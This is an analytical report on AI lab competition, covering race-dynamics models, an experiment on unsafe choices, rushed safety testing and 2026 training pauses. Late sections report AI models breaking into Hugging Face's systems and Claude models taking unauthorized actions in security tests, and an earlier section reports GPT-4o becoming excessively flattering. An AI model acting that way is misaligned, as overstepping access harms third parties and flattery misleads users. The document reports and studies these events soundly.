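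Time horizons may also exaggerate the leader's advantage in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's results with task lengths measured inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, whereas real research is messier. If both labs' models struggle with the same messy work, the leader's 27 hours may be less of an advantage than they seem.

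### What could keep a lead from growing

Followers can still copy the leader's methods, and Anthropic evidently thinks this matters. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Such secrecy could help a lead last, as could keeping the best model private so that rivals can't distill it.

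Blocking distillation may not be enough to hold followers back. American labs strengthened their defenses before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, and Moonshot still improved on K3. 佘 considers this a clear counterexample to the claim that Chinese models owe everything to distillation, and Moonshot attributes K3's gains to its own changes in architecture. The improvement is decent evidence against that claim, but Moonshot could have collected useful data before the defenses improved, so distillation may still have helped.

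Staff moving between labs have helped both leaders and laggards. Meta hired people who knew how the leaders worked, and OpenAI and Anthropic gained from people who left Google. If AI takes over more of the research, a laggard that hires a few of a rival's staff may learn less about how the rival's models improve.

Limits on compute are a stronger reason to doubt that the leader will pull away. In Cotra's formula, research speed is the square root of labor times experiment compute, so a lab whose AI multiplies its researchers' labor by nine triples its speed. A follower whose AI multiplies labor by only four can match that speed with 2.25 times as much experiment compute as the leader (√(4 × 2.25) = 3). Google and SpaceX could plausibly buy that much extra compute, but most startups couldn't.

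Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks Anthropic's acceleration already rules out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks, which implied that extra labor would hardly help. But compute could still become a bottleneck later, as AI labor keeps growing faster than the supply of chips for experiments. Davidson considers an explosive feedback loop more likely than before, though far from inevitable.

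A leader still depends on human judgment about what to research. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An AI that speeds up coding and experiments but not the choice of direction would let a lab find out sooner that a bet was wrong, but the lab could also use compute faster on a bet that its leaders refused to abandon.

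### Is the lag getting longer?

If leads were already compounding, followers should be taking longer to catch up. Epoch AI's estimate of the average open-weight lag rose from three months and seven points to four months and eight points for 2026, a small change in the expected direction. But Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag of 64 days in 2026 was slightly shorter than Llama 3.1's 71 days in 2024, even though Anthropic had been accelerating for a year by then. Ergo was much further behind. The public record therefore shows no clear trend.

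Companies that can pay for large training runs will probably keep overtaking one another often. Methods still spread within months, customers are willing to switch, and Google, Meta and SpaceX have all recovered from weak positions. The best evidence for a lasting advantage is Anthropic's acceleration and the unreleased models that contribute to it. Public rankings leave out unreleased models, so they would be late to show such a growing lead.

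## Whether falling behind makes developers less careful

A trailing lab that loses customers, researchers and investors has good reason to hurry, and it can save time by doing less safety work. Before releasing a model, a frontier lab tests whether the model could help someone make a weapon or break into computer systems, and whether it deceives its users. Each extra week of testing gives a rival another chance to release something first.

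Many writers on AI risk expect competition to make developers less careful. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on AI safety, lists race dynamics among the conditions that make every other risk worse, because they push companies to deploy systems before testing them adequately. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) makes a similar argument about the United States and China. But evidence that racing is bad for safety doesn't by itself show that labs that have fallen behind take more risks than others, since competition might make every lab less careful, or mainly the leader, which has a position to defend.

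### A race in which safety costs speed

Much of the later theory builds on a model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

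A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival wins and its AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team dislikes a rival's victory. The team doesn't care who wins when e = 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e = 1. Enmity needn't involve malice, since a lab might believe that its rival would use powerful AI badly.

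Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by a gap of Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, and its expected payoff is then about s − Δ. If the follower accepts defeat, the leader's AI works with probability s, so the follower expects s(1 − e). It accepts defeat as long as

s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

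The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, because its expected payoff equals its safety level, s. If s were above Δ/e, the follower would have an incentive to overtake the leader. The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1.

With a gap of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.5, the leader's safety level rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. The follower could then win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, but its expected payoff would be about 0.3, the same as if it let the leader win (0.6 × 0.5). If the two teams are exactly level, any enmity pushes safety to zero.

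In this model, the disaster always comes from the leader, because the follower never gets to finish its AI. The leader also becomes more careful as the follower drops further back. The model therefore gives good reason to worry about close races, but none to worry about a lab that has fallen far behind.

### More teams and more information

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous by narrowing the gap between the top two. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, capability matters much more for winning than skipping precautions does. The gap in capability between the top two of n teams averages μ/(n + 1), which is a third of μ with two teams and a sixth with five.

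How careful teams are also depends on what they know. Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all choose the same safety level, s. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more than losing to an equally safe rival, so the team gains εse/μ. But the team would have won anyway in one case out of n, and the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster in those cases, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal when s = μ/(en). If that value is above 1, the teams choose the maximum safety level of 1.

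The table applies the model's formulas to a race with μ = 2 and e = 1:

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Not knowing rivals' capabilities can lower the risk of disaster because a team can't tell when it is in a close race. Once everyone's capability is public, a leader with a rival right behind it knows that it has to cut safety to stay ahead. But ignorance can also raise the risk. With two teams, μ = 0.4 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 82% if teams know only their own capability and 73% if they know everyone's. Adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and μ is high, because only weak teams then take risks with safety, and a weak team seldom wins against many rivals.

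*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) takes a more favorable view of openness, finding that making capabilities public is usually less risky than keeping them private. Rivals who learn each other's capabilities may discover that they are close and slash their safety, or that they are far apart and stop competing so hard. The paper also finds that races tend to be more dangerous when a small lead makes a big difference to the chance of winning. Armstrong's model is the extreme case, in which even the smallest lead guarantees victory. Frontier labs have repeatedly lost first place on benchmarks and won it back, so a small lead has been much less decisive in their race, at least so far.

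### When a laggard gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which the laggard can itself cause a disaster. The paper focuses on rival states, but much of its reasoning carries over to companies. The race lasts many periods, and in each one the two rivals decide whether to deploy a technology now or wait until they understand it better. A rival that deploys can use its most powerful version, which is more likely to win and more likely to cause a disaster, or a weaker version that it understands well. Both rivals learn at random times, so the laggard may catch up.

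The laggard waits to deploy until it has caught up if enmity is moderate or its technology has little chance of winning, but it risks deploying early if enmity is high and its technology is fairly good. In one example from Stafford and colleagues, a laggard that deploys the best version it has runs an 11% risk of disaster. After catching up, it could deploy equally powerful technology with a 1% risk. Closing the gap makes this race safer, whereas in Armstrong's model it makes the race more dangerous. The leader may also deploy early, partly to end the race before the laggard does something reckless.

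Stafford and colleagues compare this with a footrace. Runners who are level have a fair chance without cheating, and those far behind give up, but a runner slightly too far back to win honestly may cheat. Among AI companies, a startup near the frontier fits that description better than Google or Meta, whose other businesses would survive a lost race. Micah Hill-Smith's remark that leading on models is nearly a matter of survival for OpenAI and Anthropic suggests that either could end up in that position after a bad year.

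Better safety research can also make disaster more likely in this model. In an example with low enmity, both rivals always deploy their most powerful version if its risk of disaster is below about 17%, and hold back if the risk is above about 20%. An improvement that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore lead them to deploy a version they had been avoiding, and the overall chance of disaster would rise. A larger improvement would lower that chance again.

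More recent models focus on companies. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, which makes AGI more dangerous when it arrives. Once the market passes a critical size, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

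*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes, more bleakly, that firms may deploy early however large the catastrophe would be. This could happen, for example, if a firm expects its rival to deploy an equally dangerous system anyway. The firm would then face the same catastrophe whether it went first or second, so only the advantage of going first would affect its decision. This reasoning fails if waiting would make the system safer or persuade the rival to wait too.

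Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, show that the outcome of a race depends heavily on how quickly rivals see each other stop. In their model, two firms advance a dangerous technology until they decide to stop. If each firm notices immediately when the other stops, competition can push them only to a definite limit. If they find out slowly enough, both may continue until a disaster occurs. In Armstrong's model, teams choose their level of safety once, at the same moment, so they can't respond to each other's restraint.

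A company might also reduce the danger by making victory less valuable. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends Armstrong's model by having firms promise to give away much of any enormous profit. If a firm would share its winnings, it gains less by cutting safety, and its rivals have less reason to fear losing.

These models show that sensible, well-informed people could cut safety in a race even though they would all prefer not to. We can't use them to estimate how much real labs cut, because nobody has measured the enmity between OpenAI and Google or how much speed a lab gains by testing less. The models also generally treat safety as purely a disadvantage in the race. Some safety work is, but customers also want reliable AI, and a lab can lose business if its coding agent deletes someone's files.

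### An experiment with 338 people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished and 338 were included in the main analysis. Each participant played a company racing against one other participant. The game simplifies an earlier model that Han helped develop in *To regulate or not* (2019), in which developers who follow safety procedures pay a cost and move more slowly.

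In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also paid more immediately:

| Player's choice | Payment if the rival chose Safe | Payment if the rival chose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, for an average of nine. Whoever had taken more steps won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. Choosing Unsafe could cause a setback that wiped out a winner's entire earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, for example, a winner who chose Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

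Two players who always chose Safe would expect 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe would expect 61.2 each at the lowest risk level, 27.2 at the 60% level and 6.8 at the 90% level. At the two higher levels, players would therefore do far better on average if both always chose Safe.

### The predictions that failed

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions in advance, which prevents researchers from choosing a hypothesis after seeing the results. They expected participants to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but the two groups did not differ significantly. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time in the 60% group and 56.4% in the 90% group.

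The researchers also predicted that people's general willingness to take risks would affect their choices. Before the race, each participant picked one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed payment of 28 units to a coin toss between 2 and 70 units. These choices didn't predict who would choose Unsafe, and the effect of risk preferences was no stronger in the 90% group.

Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group after seeing that participants weren't behaving as their original model predicted. Its members chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time, significantly more often than either of the other groups. But they took part months later, and 69% of them were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. In regressions that adjust for nationality, age, sex and risk preferences, the differences between the risk levels are no longer significant. People probably respond to a drop in risk from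 60% to 10%, but this experiment is weak evidence for it.

### Copying a rival, and falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 individual decisions. Most clearly, participants tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. In the regression with all the interactions between the main variables, a rival's Unsafe move multiplied the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 1.9 if the participant had just played Safe. That would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe, for example, to about 66%. Participants who opened with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later, although this pattern was weaker.

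The evidence for copying is weaker than it looks, because part of the apparent effect may come from pairs in which both players preferred Unsafe from the start. Fernández Domingos and Han also ran the type of regression they had registered in advance, which gives each pair its own baseline. In that regression, the rival's last move has a smaller effect, with a p-value of 0.057, just above the usual 0.05 cutoff for statistical significance. (A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this strong if there were no real effect.)

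Evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker still. In one full regression, participants who were further ahead chose Unsafe significantly less often (p = 0.048). The p-value was 0.113 in another full regression that differed only in leaving out each participant's first-round choice, and 0.064 in the regression with a baseline for each pair.

Even the significant result applies only when both players chose Safe in the previous round. Adding up the coefficients in that regression gives the estimated effect of being one step further ahead in each situation:

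| Previous round | Effect on the log-odds of choosing Unsafe |
|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | −0.296 |
| Participant chose Safe, rival chose Unsafe | −0.078 |
| Participant chose Unsafe, rival chose Safe | +0.170 |
| Both chose Unsafe | +0.205 |

A negative number means that players who were behind chose Unsafe more often. After two Safe moves, being one step behind would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 57%. But the number is positive whenever the participant had just played Unsafe, so in those situations players who were ahead chose Unsafe more often. Two simpler regressions that estimate one average effect of race position also give positive numbers, though neither is statistically significant at the usual level.

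The effect of position is hard to measure here because players get ahead by choosing Unsafe, so those in front tend to be people who like taking risks. This could hide a real tendency to gamble when behind. Controlling for the first-round choice removes some of the problem, which may be why the effect looks stronger in that regression. An experimenter could remove it properly by randomly assigning some participants to start a few steps behind.

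The title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development*, therefore overstates the finding. "Drives" implies a cause, but Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading their regressions as causal. They found the position effect while exploring the data, it is barely significant in one specification, and its sign depends on the players' previous moves. The evidence is stronger that players answer a rival's unsafe move with one of their own.

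The study's evolutionary model doesn't support the claim either. It simulates a population that gradually adopts whichever of four strategies earns the highest payoff, and none of the four depends on who is ahead. Two always make the same choice. The other two copy the rival's last move, one after opening with Safe and the other after opening with Unsafe. The model roughly reproduces the differences between risk levels, but only when the simulated players respond weakly to payoffs and often switch strategies at random. When they respond more strongly, Unsafe choices nearly vanish in the 90% group, whereas real participants in that group chose Unsafe more than half the time.

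The rules also protect losing players from setbacks, which only winners and tied players can suffer. Someone who is sure to lose can therefore choose Unsafe in every round and collect the higher payments without risk. At the 90% level, a player can even earn more by losing on purpose. Against a rival who always chooses Unsafe, a player who opens with Safe and then copies the rival stays half a step behind and can expect 16.6 units, compared with 6.8 for choosing Unsafe from the start. Participants who chose Unsafe when they were behind may simply have understood this. A lab in second place has no such protection, because its model can hurt people whether or not a rival has a better one.

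Every participant had a rival, so without a comparison group playing alone with the same payments and risks, the experiment can't show that competition itself makes people less careful. It does show that many people, playing for a few pounds, will keep taking a risk that leaves both sides worse off. Executives have more at stake and get more advice, but they may be just as reluctant to be the only one playing safe.

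### Rushed work in structural biology

*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studies whether competition makes research worse, using records from structural biology, a field where the effects of haste can be measured. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The archive records several measures of how well each structure fits the experimental data, including its resolution, or how fine a detail the experiment could detect.

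Hill and Stein estimated how important each protein looked before anyone had solved its structure, using facts such as how many papers had already been written about it. Important proteins should attract more teams, and a team that fears being beaten should publish sooner, with less time to improve its work. Compared with proteins at the 10th percentile of estimated importance, those at the 90th were 60% more likely to be the subject of a race. Scientists finished their structures more than two months faster, and the quality of those structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. If quality follows a bell curve, a drop of that size would move an average structure to about the 24th percentile.

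Hill and Stein found evidence that competition is a cause of the poor quality of work on important proteins. Those proteins might also be harder to solve, but adjusting for complexity made little difference. A better check came from some federally funded groups that solve structures to cover as many kinds of protein as possible, and care much less about publishing first. If difficulty explained the poor quality, these groups should have had the same trouble with important proteins, but the link between importance and low quality was weaker in their work.

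Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment in several scientific fields, in which they randomly varied how much competition researchers believed a project faced. Researchers who thought the project was very competitive said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks. The experiment is more relevant to AI labs than the archive data because it deals directly with skipped checks, but survey answers may differ from what people do at work.

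Scientists rush even though second place is worth a good deal. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) found that teams that lost a race received 21% fewer citations than the winners. So a race doesn't have to be winner-take-all to affect the quality of people's work. AI races aren't winner-take-all either, since a company that comes second keeps many of its customers.

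Other scientists eventually recovered most of the lost quality by solving the same structures again. But a better structure usually requires a new experiment, which costs about $120,000. Hill and Stein put the total cost since 1971 at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. AI companies can often fix a released model more cheaply with an update, which may make them more willing to release early. But an update can't undo serious harm, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

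Their work is the best evidence here that competition lowers the quality of skilled professionals' work. It doesn't show how laggards behave, because teams in structural biology keep their progress secret and usually don't know who is ahead. It also measures the quality of the product itself. Customers notice a model's quality but not its safety tests, so a lab under pressure might protect the quality and save time on the tests.

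### Shorter testing at AI labs

The most direct reports about AI labs concern OpenAI. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that staff had felt pressure to rush the safety tests of GPT-4o to meet a launch date in May. The company squeezed the tests into about a week and had invited employees to a launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the group responsible for the tests said the testing had been sufficient but that this wasn't the best way to do it.

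In April 2025, shortly before OpenAI released o3, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's staff and outside testers were getting days to test new models, when they used to get months. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one of them said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. People familiar with the process blamed competition. OpenAI said that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation, and that it had tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. METR, which tested o3 before its release, wrote that it had relatively little time to do so.

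OpenAI's reply is partly convincing. Automated tests can do in hours what once took people weeks, and a model that differs little from its predecessor needs less testing. But automation works best for dangers that testers already know how to look for. If people need two months to discover an unexpected ability, running the known tests faster won't help them find it. The number of days spent on testing is an imperfect measure of care, but a drop from months to days is large enough to count as evidence of less care.

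Other companies have drawn criticism for publishing safety information late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety document for the model about three weeks later. The company said the release was experimental and it had already tested the model. xAI released Grok 4 that July without a safety report, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticized the company. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said the company had tested for dangerous abilities, and xAI published a report in August. Without a published report, outsiders can't check how well a lab tested its model, though a missing report doesn't prove that the lab skipped the tests.

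In April 2025 OpenAI revised the policy that governs its most dangerous models, saying that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change, and to make one only if this didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. This is better evidence than an anonymous complaint, because the company stated its intention in advance. The policy resembles the copying in the experiment, since one lab's precautions depend partly on another's, and it applies whether OpenAI is ahead or behind.

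A lab can also release a flawed model without any obvious push from a rival. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then withdrew the update within days because the model had become excessively flattering. OpenAI said that some expert testers had thought the model's behavior seemed slightly off, but it released the update anyway because users in its trials liked it. The company misjudged which evidence to trust, and more testing time might not have helped.

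### Were the hurried labs behind?

Most of these reports aren't about developers that had fallen behind. OpenAI was at or near the front when it launched GPT-4o and o3, and Gemini 2.5 Pro topped a popular leaderboard when it came out. That fits the close race in Armstrong's model better than the desperate laggard in Stafford's. But journalists pay more attention to OpenAI than to smaller labs, and more of its former employees talk to reporters, so carelessness elsewhere may go unreported.

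Comparisons between companies, however, give the impression that those further behind are less careful. Grey and Segerie reproduce grades that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, gave seven companies in summer 2025 for their plans to control extremely capable AI. Anthropic got the highest score, 1.0, which was only a D. Google DeepMind got 0.77 and OpenAI 0.67. The companies generally further behind scored lower, with 0.33 for Meta, 0.23 for xAI, and zero for DeepSeek and Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI).

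The grades fit the idea that falling behind makes labs careless, but other explanations are at least as plausible. Anthropic's founders started the company largely out of concern about safety, so its score probably reflects their beliefs more than its position in the race. A company that expects to stay behind may see little need to plan for AI it doesn't expect to build first. The institute also graded plans for future systems, which may have little to do with how carefully a company tests its current ones.

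Following one company as its position changes would be more informative. Google hurried when it was behind in February 2023, and nobody checked Bard's advertisement. When it was behind again in the summer of 2026, it let two release dates pass. Meta released Llama 4 while it was behind but held back the largest model in the family. These delays show that a company that is behind won't always rush, especially when a weak release would embarrass it. But both companies delayed mostly because the models weren't good enough, so the delays aren't evidence that either had become more careful about safety.

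The labs have records that could settle whether falling behind makes them less careful. For each release, they know when testing began, what the testers found, whether anyone asked for more time, and whether the launch date moved. An outside assessor could use several years of these records to compare releases made just after a rival took the lead with releases made while the lab was comfortably ahead. If testing was consistently shorter after a rival took the lead, for models of similar size and novelty, falling behind would be a likely cause.

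## Slowing down while rivals continue

A lab that finds something dangerous can stop to deal with it even if its rivals continue. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew a promise to do this, and that summer OpenAI paused some of its most important training. By September Anthropic had paused some of its training too.

### The promise Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It listed levels of dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic promised to stop if a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready. The original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, was that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI policy research group, describes the promise as covering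 both development and deployment.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the promise. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of what other companies do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The recommendations for the industry are much stricter, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

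Anthropic's main reason was that risk depends on what every developer does. If one paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admitted that this situation had not yet arisen. Firstpost reported that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, said it made little sense to make such commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

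In the post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either, and stronger models were available by the time a longer laboratory trial finished. Politicians had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Some of the strictest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to achieve alone, and Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research institute, that calls the highest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible".

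Without the argument about rivals, these other reasons don't justify dropping the promise. The old policy was meant for cases where Anthropic couldn't provide the safeguards its models needed, and it required a pause in those cases. A company with no competitors could respond to a security standard nobody could yet meet by waiting until someone did. The ambiguity of the tests is a better reason to rewrite the policy, because it's hard to keep a promise that depends on a threshold when nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it. But Anthropic had already been applying the stricter safeguards in doubtful cases.

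Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May. In June, after giving up its own commitment to slow down, it called for a mechanism that would let frontier developers slow down or pause together and check that the others had done so. They would use it if AI began improving itself faster than society could manage (The Next Web, *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*).

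### What OpenAI stopped, and for how long

In July, OpenAI models in internal testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be skilled enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level in OpenAI's safety framework. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had slowed down to improve its monitoring, security and alignment work.

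News reports usually described this as a two-week pause, but OpenAI had stopped several kinds of work for different lengths of time:

| Work | How long it stopped |
|---|---|
| Running frontier models in research clusters with code or internet tools | OpenAI restored a limited version "fairly quickly" and reviewed the rest case by case |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
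| Astra training and tests that didn't meet the new security rules | Much of it was still paused on 18 August |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August, with no end date |

OpenAI didn't mention a pause in pretraining. It continued smaller training runs to check how its models behaved, and it moved safety research to the new, more secure systems first.

Anthropic initially suggested that it had no need to follow, arguing that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Less than two weeks later, it disclosed a similar pause. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic had stopped its riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks after Claude models took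 unauthorized actions during security tests. Anthropic had disclosed the incidents in July, so it had probably stopped some of this training before it defended its guardrails in August. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams temporarily stopped developing new features.

A company can abandon a promise to pause and still pause when it sees a reason to. But rivals can plan around a promise, and outsiders can hold the company to it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, made this point to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. He called the pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

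OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, sixteen days after its announcement. Five days later, the company revealed that a stronger, unreleased model had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, so the pause hadn't kept OpenAI from having a more powerful model. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman said the company shouldn't train or deploy a model without a credible case that people could control it. That rule would be stricter than the promise Anthropic dropped if OpenAI applied it before every large training run.

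Anthropic went further on 30 November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause could reduce Anthropic's sales if rivals release better models. But pausing releases doesn't by itself slow research, because a lab can keep using an unreleased model to build the next one.

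### The cost to OpenAI

OpenAI wrote that its new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. Its rivals kept releasing models. Meta's Muse Glimmer came out on 10 August, Grok 4.6 came out later that summer, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 shortly before Astra. All three models were well under way before OpenAI paused.

A lab that loses two weeks of progress falls only slightly behind. The length of task that AI agents can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months, so two weeks is 0.13 doublings. If a rival's model can complete 27-hour tasks, the lab's own model can complete tasks of nearly 25 hours, and few customers would switch over that difference.

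Over time, the new monitoring could delay research more than the pause. OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20% to the computing power used by the models being monitored. Heath (2026) notes in *Will Anthropic slow down?* that this isn't 20% of all the company's internal use, but still calls it a substantial tax. Suppose half of OpenAI's research compute goes to running monitored models. The same research then takes 10% more compute, so a fixed supply of chips does about 9% less of it. If research speed depends on the square root of experiment compute, as in Cotra's estimate, research slows by a little under 5%. Over a year, that is a delay of about two and a half weeks, slightly more than the pause.

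OpenAI's results show no clear loss from the pause in August. Its revenue kept growing until the end of September, then stalled for two months, but early testers' dislike of GPT-6.2 explains the stall more directly than the pause does. Astra scored no higher than OpenAI's previous model on Artificial Analysis's general index, which might mean that it received less reinforcement learning than planned. It might equally mean that OpenAI chose to make the model more efficient, since Astra used far fewer tokens on coding tasks.

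Comparing OpenAI with its rivals doesn't show whether slowing down set it back either, because Anthropic had slowed down too. Google hadn't announced a similar pause, and in late October it took first place on the index for up to three weeks. If the summer's pauses delayed Anthropic's and OpenAI's next models by two weeks, they could explain most of Google's time in first place, but no one outside the labs knows whether they caused such a delay. The largest training run is the most likely source of a serious setback, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed what it expected from that run.

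### Will someone build it anyway?

People who warn about powerful AI while building it usually defend themselves with an argument like Anthropic's, which depends on all three of these claims: powerful AI is coming whatever one company does, it will be safer if a careful company is in front, and a careful company that falls behind will have no influence over what happens. The evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others.

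The claim that others will continue if one developer pauses is strong over the next few months. Suppose the leader is two months ahead of its nearest rival and stops for six months, while the rival continues at its old speed. The next advance arrives two months late, and the former leader ends up four months behind. In 2025 and early 2026, no company held first place on Epoch AI's index for much more than three months at a time. A leader that paused alone would therefore have delayed the frontier by weeks or months.

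This calculation leaves out what followers learn from the leader. Other labs had reasoning models within five months of OpenAI's, and Anthropic asked METR to remove details from its October report because they could speed up other developers. A leader that stopped would no longer show rivals which methods worked, so the real delay would be longer than two months.

Labs that predict their rivals will continue also help make that prediction true. Each of five companies can truthfully say that the other four would continue if it paused, so all five continue. Governments can argue the same way. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in September that America couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

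But many people at the labs want to be able to slow down. In July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the pace of automated AI research (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it within hours. This support makes an agreement among the American labs more plausible than it looked in February, but it doesn't answer Bessent's argument, because Chinese developers are only months behind and Moonshot kept improving its models after American labs made copying harder.

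If powerful AI is inevitable, a long pause by one company would probably achieve little, but it doesn't follow that the whole field must move at its present speed.

### Does a careful leader make AI safer?

Anthropic hoped to influence others through a "race to the top" on safety, and this partly happened. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy. Some companies also copied its filters for questions about biological weapons, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since required developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks.

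Other companies can also follow a leader that relaxes its rules. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* described a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, and faster development gives companies a reason to loosen their commitments further. Anthropic's February change is an example of the second half, since the company cited rivals as a reason for it. Nobody has shown that another company weakened its policy because of Anthropic.

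On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the center attacked the company's reputation more directly by organizing *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while the company "races to build it first". It also accuses Anthropic of using its safety reputation to win over investors and employees, weakening its pledges, and lobbying for regulation that serves its own interests. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". Six days later, the newsletter *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported more than 1,000 signatories. Anthropic had meanwhile raised over $81 billion in its share offering, so the statement had not deterred investors.

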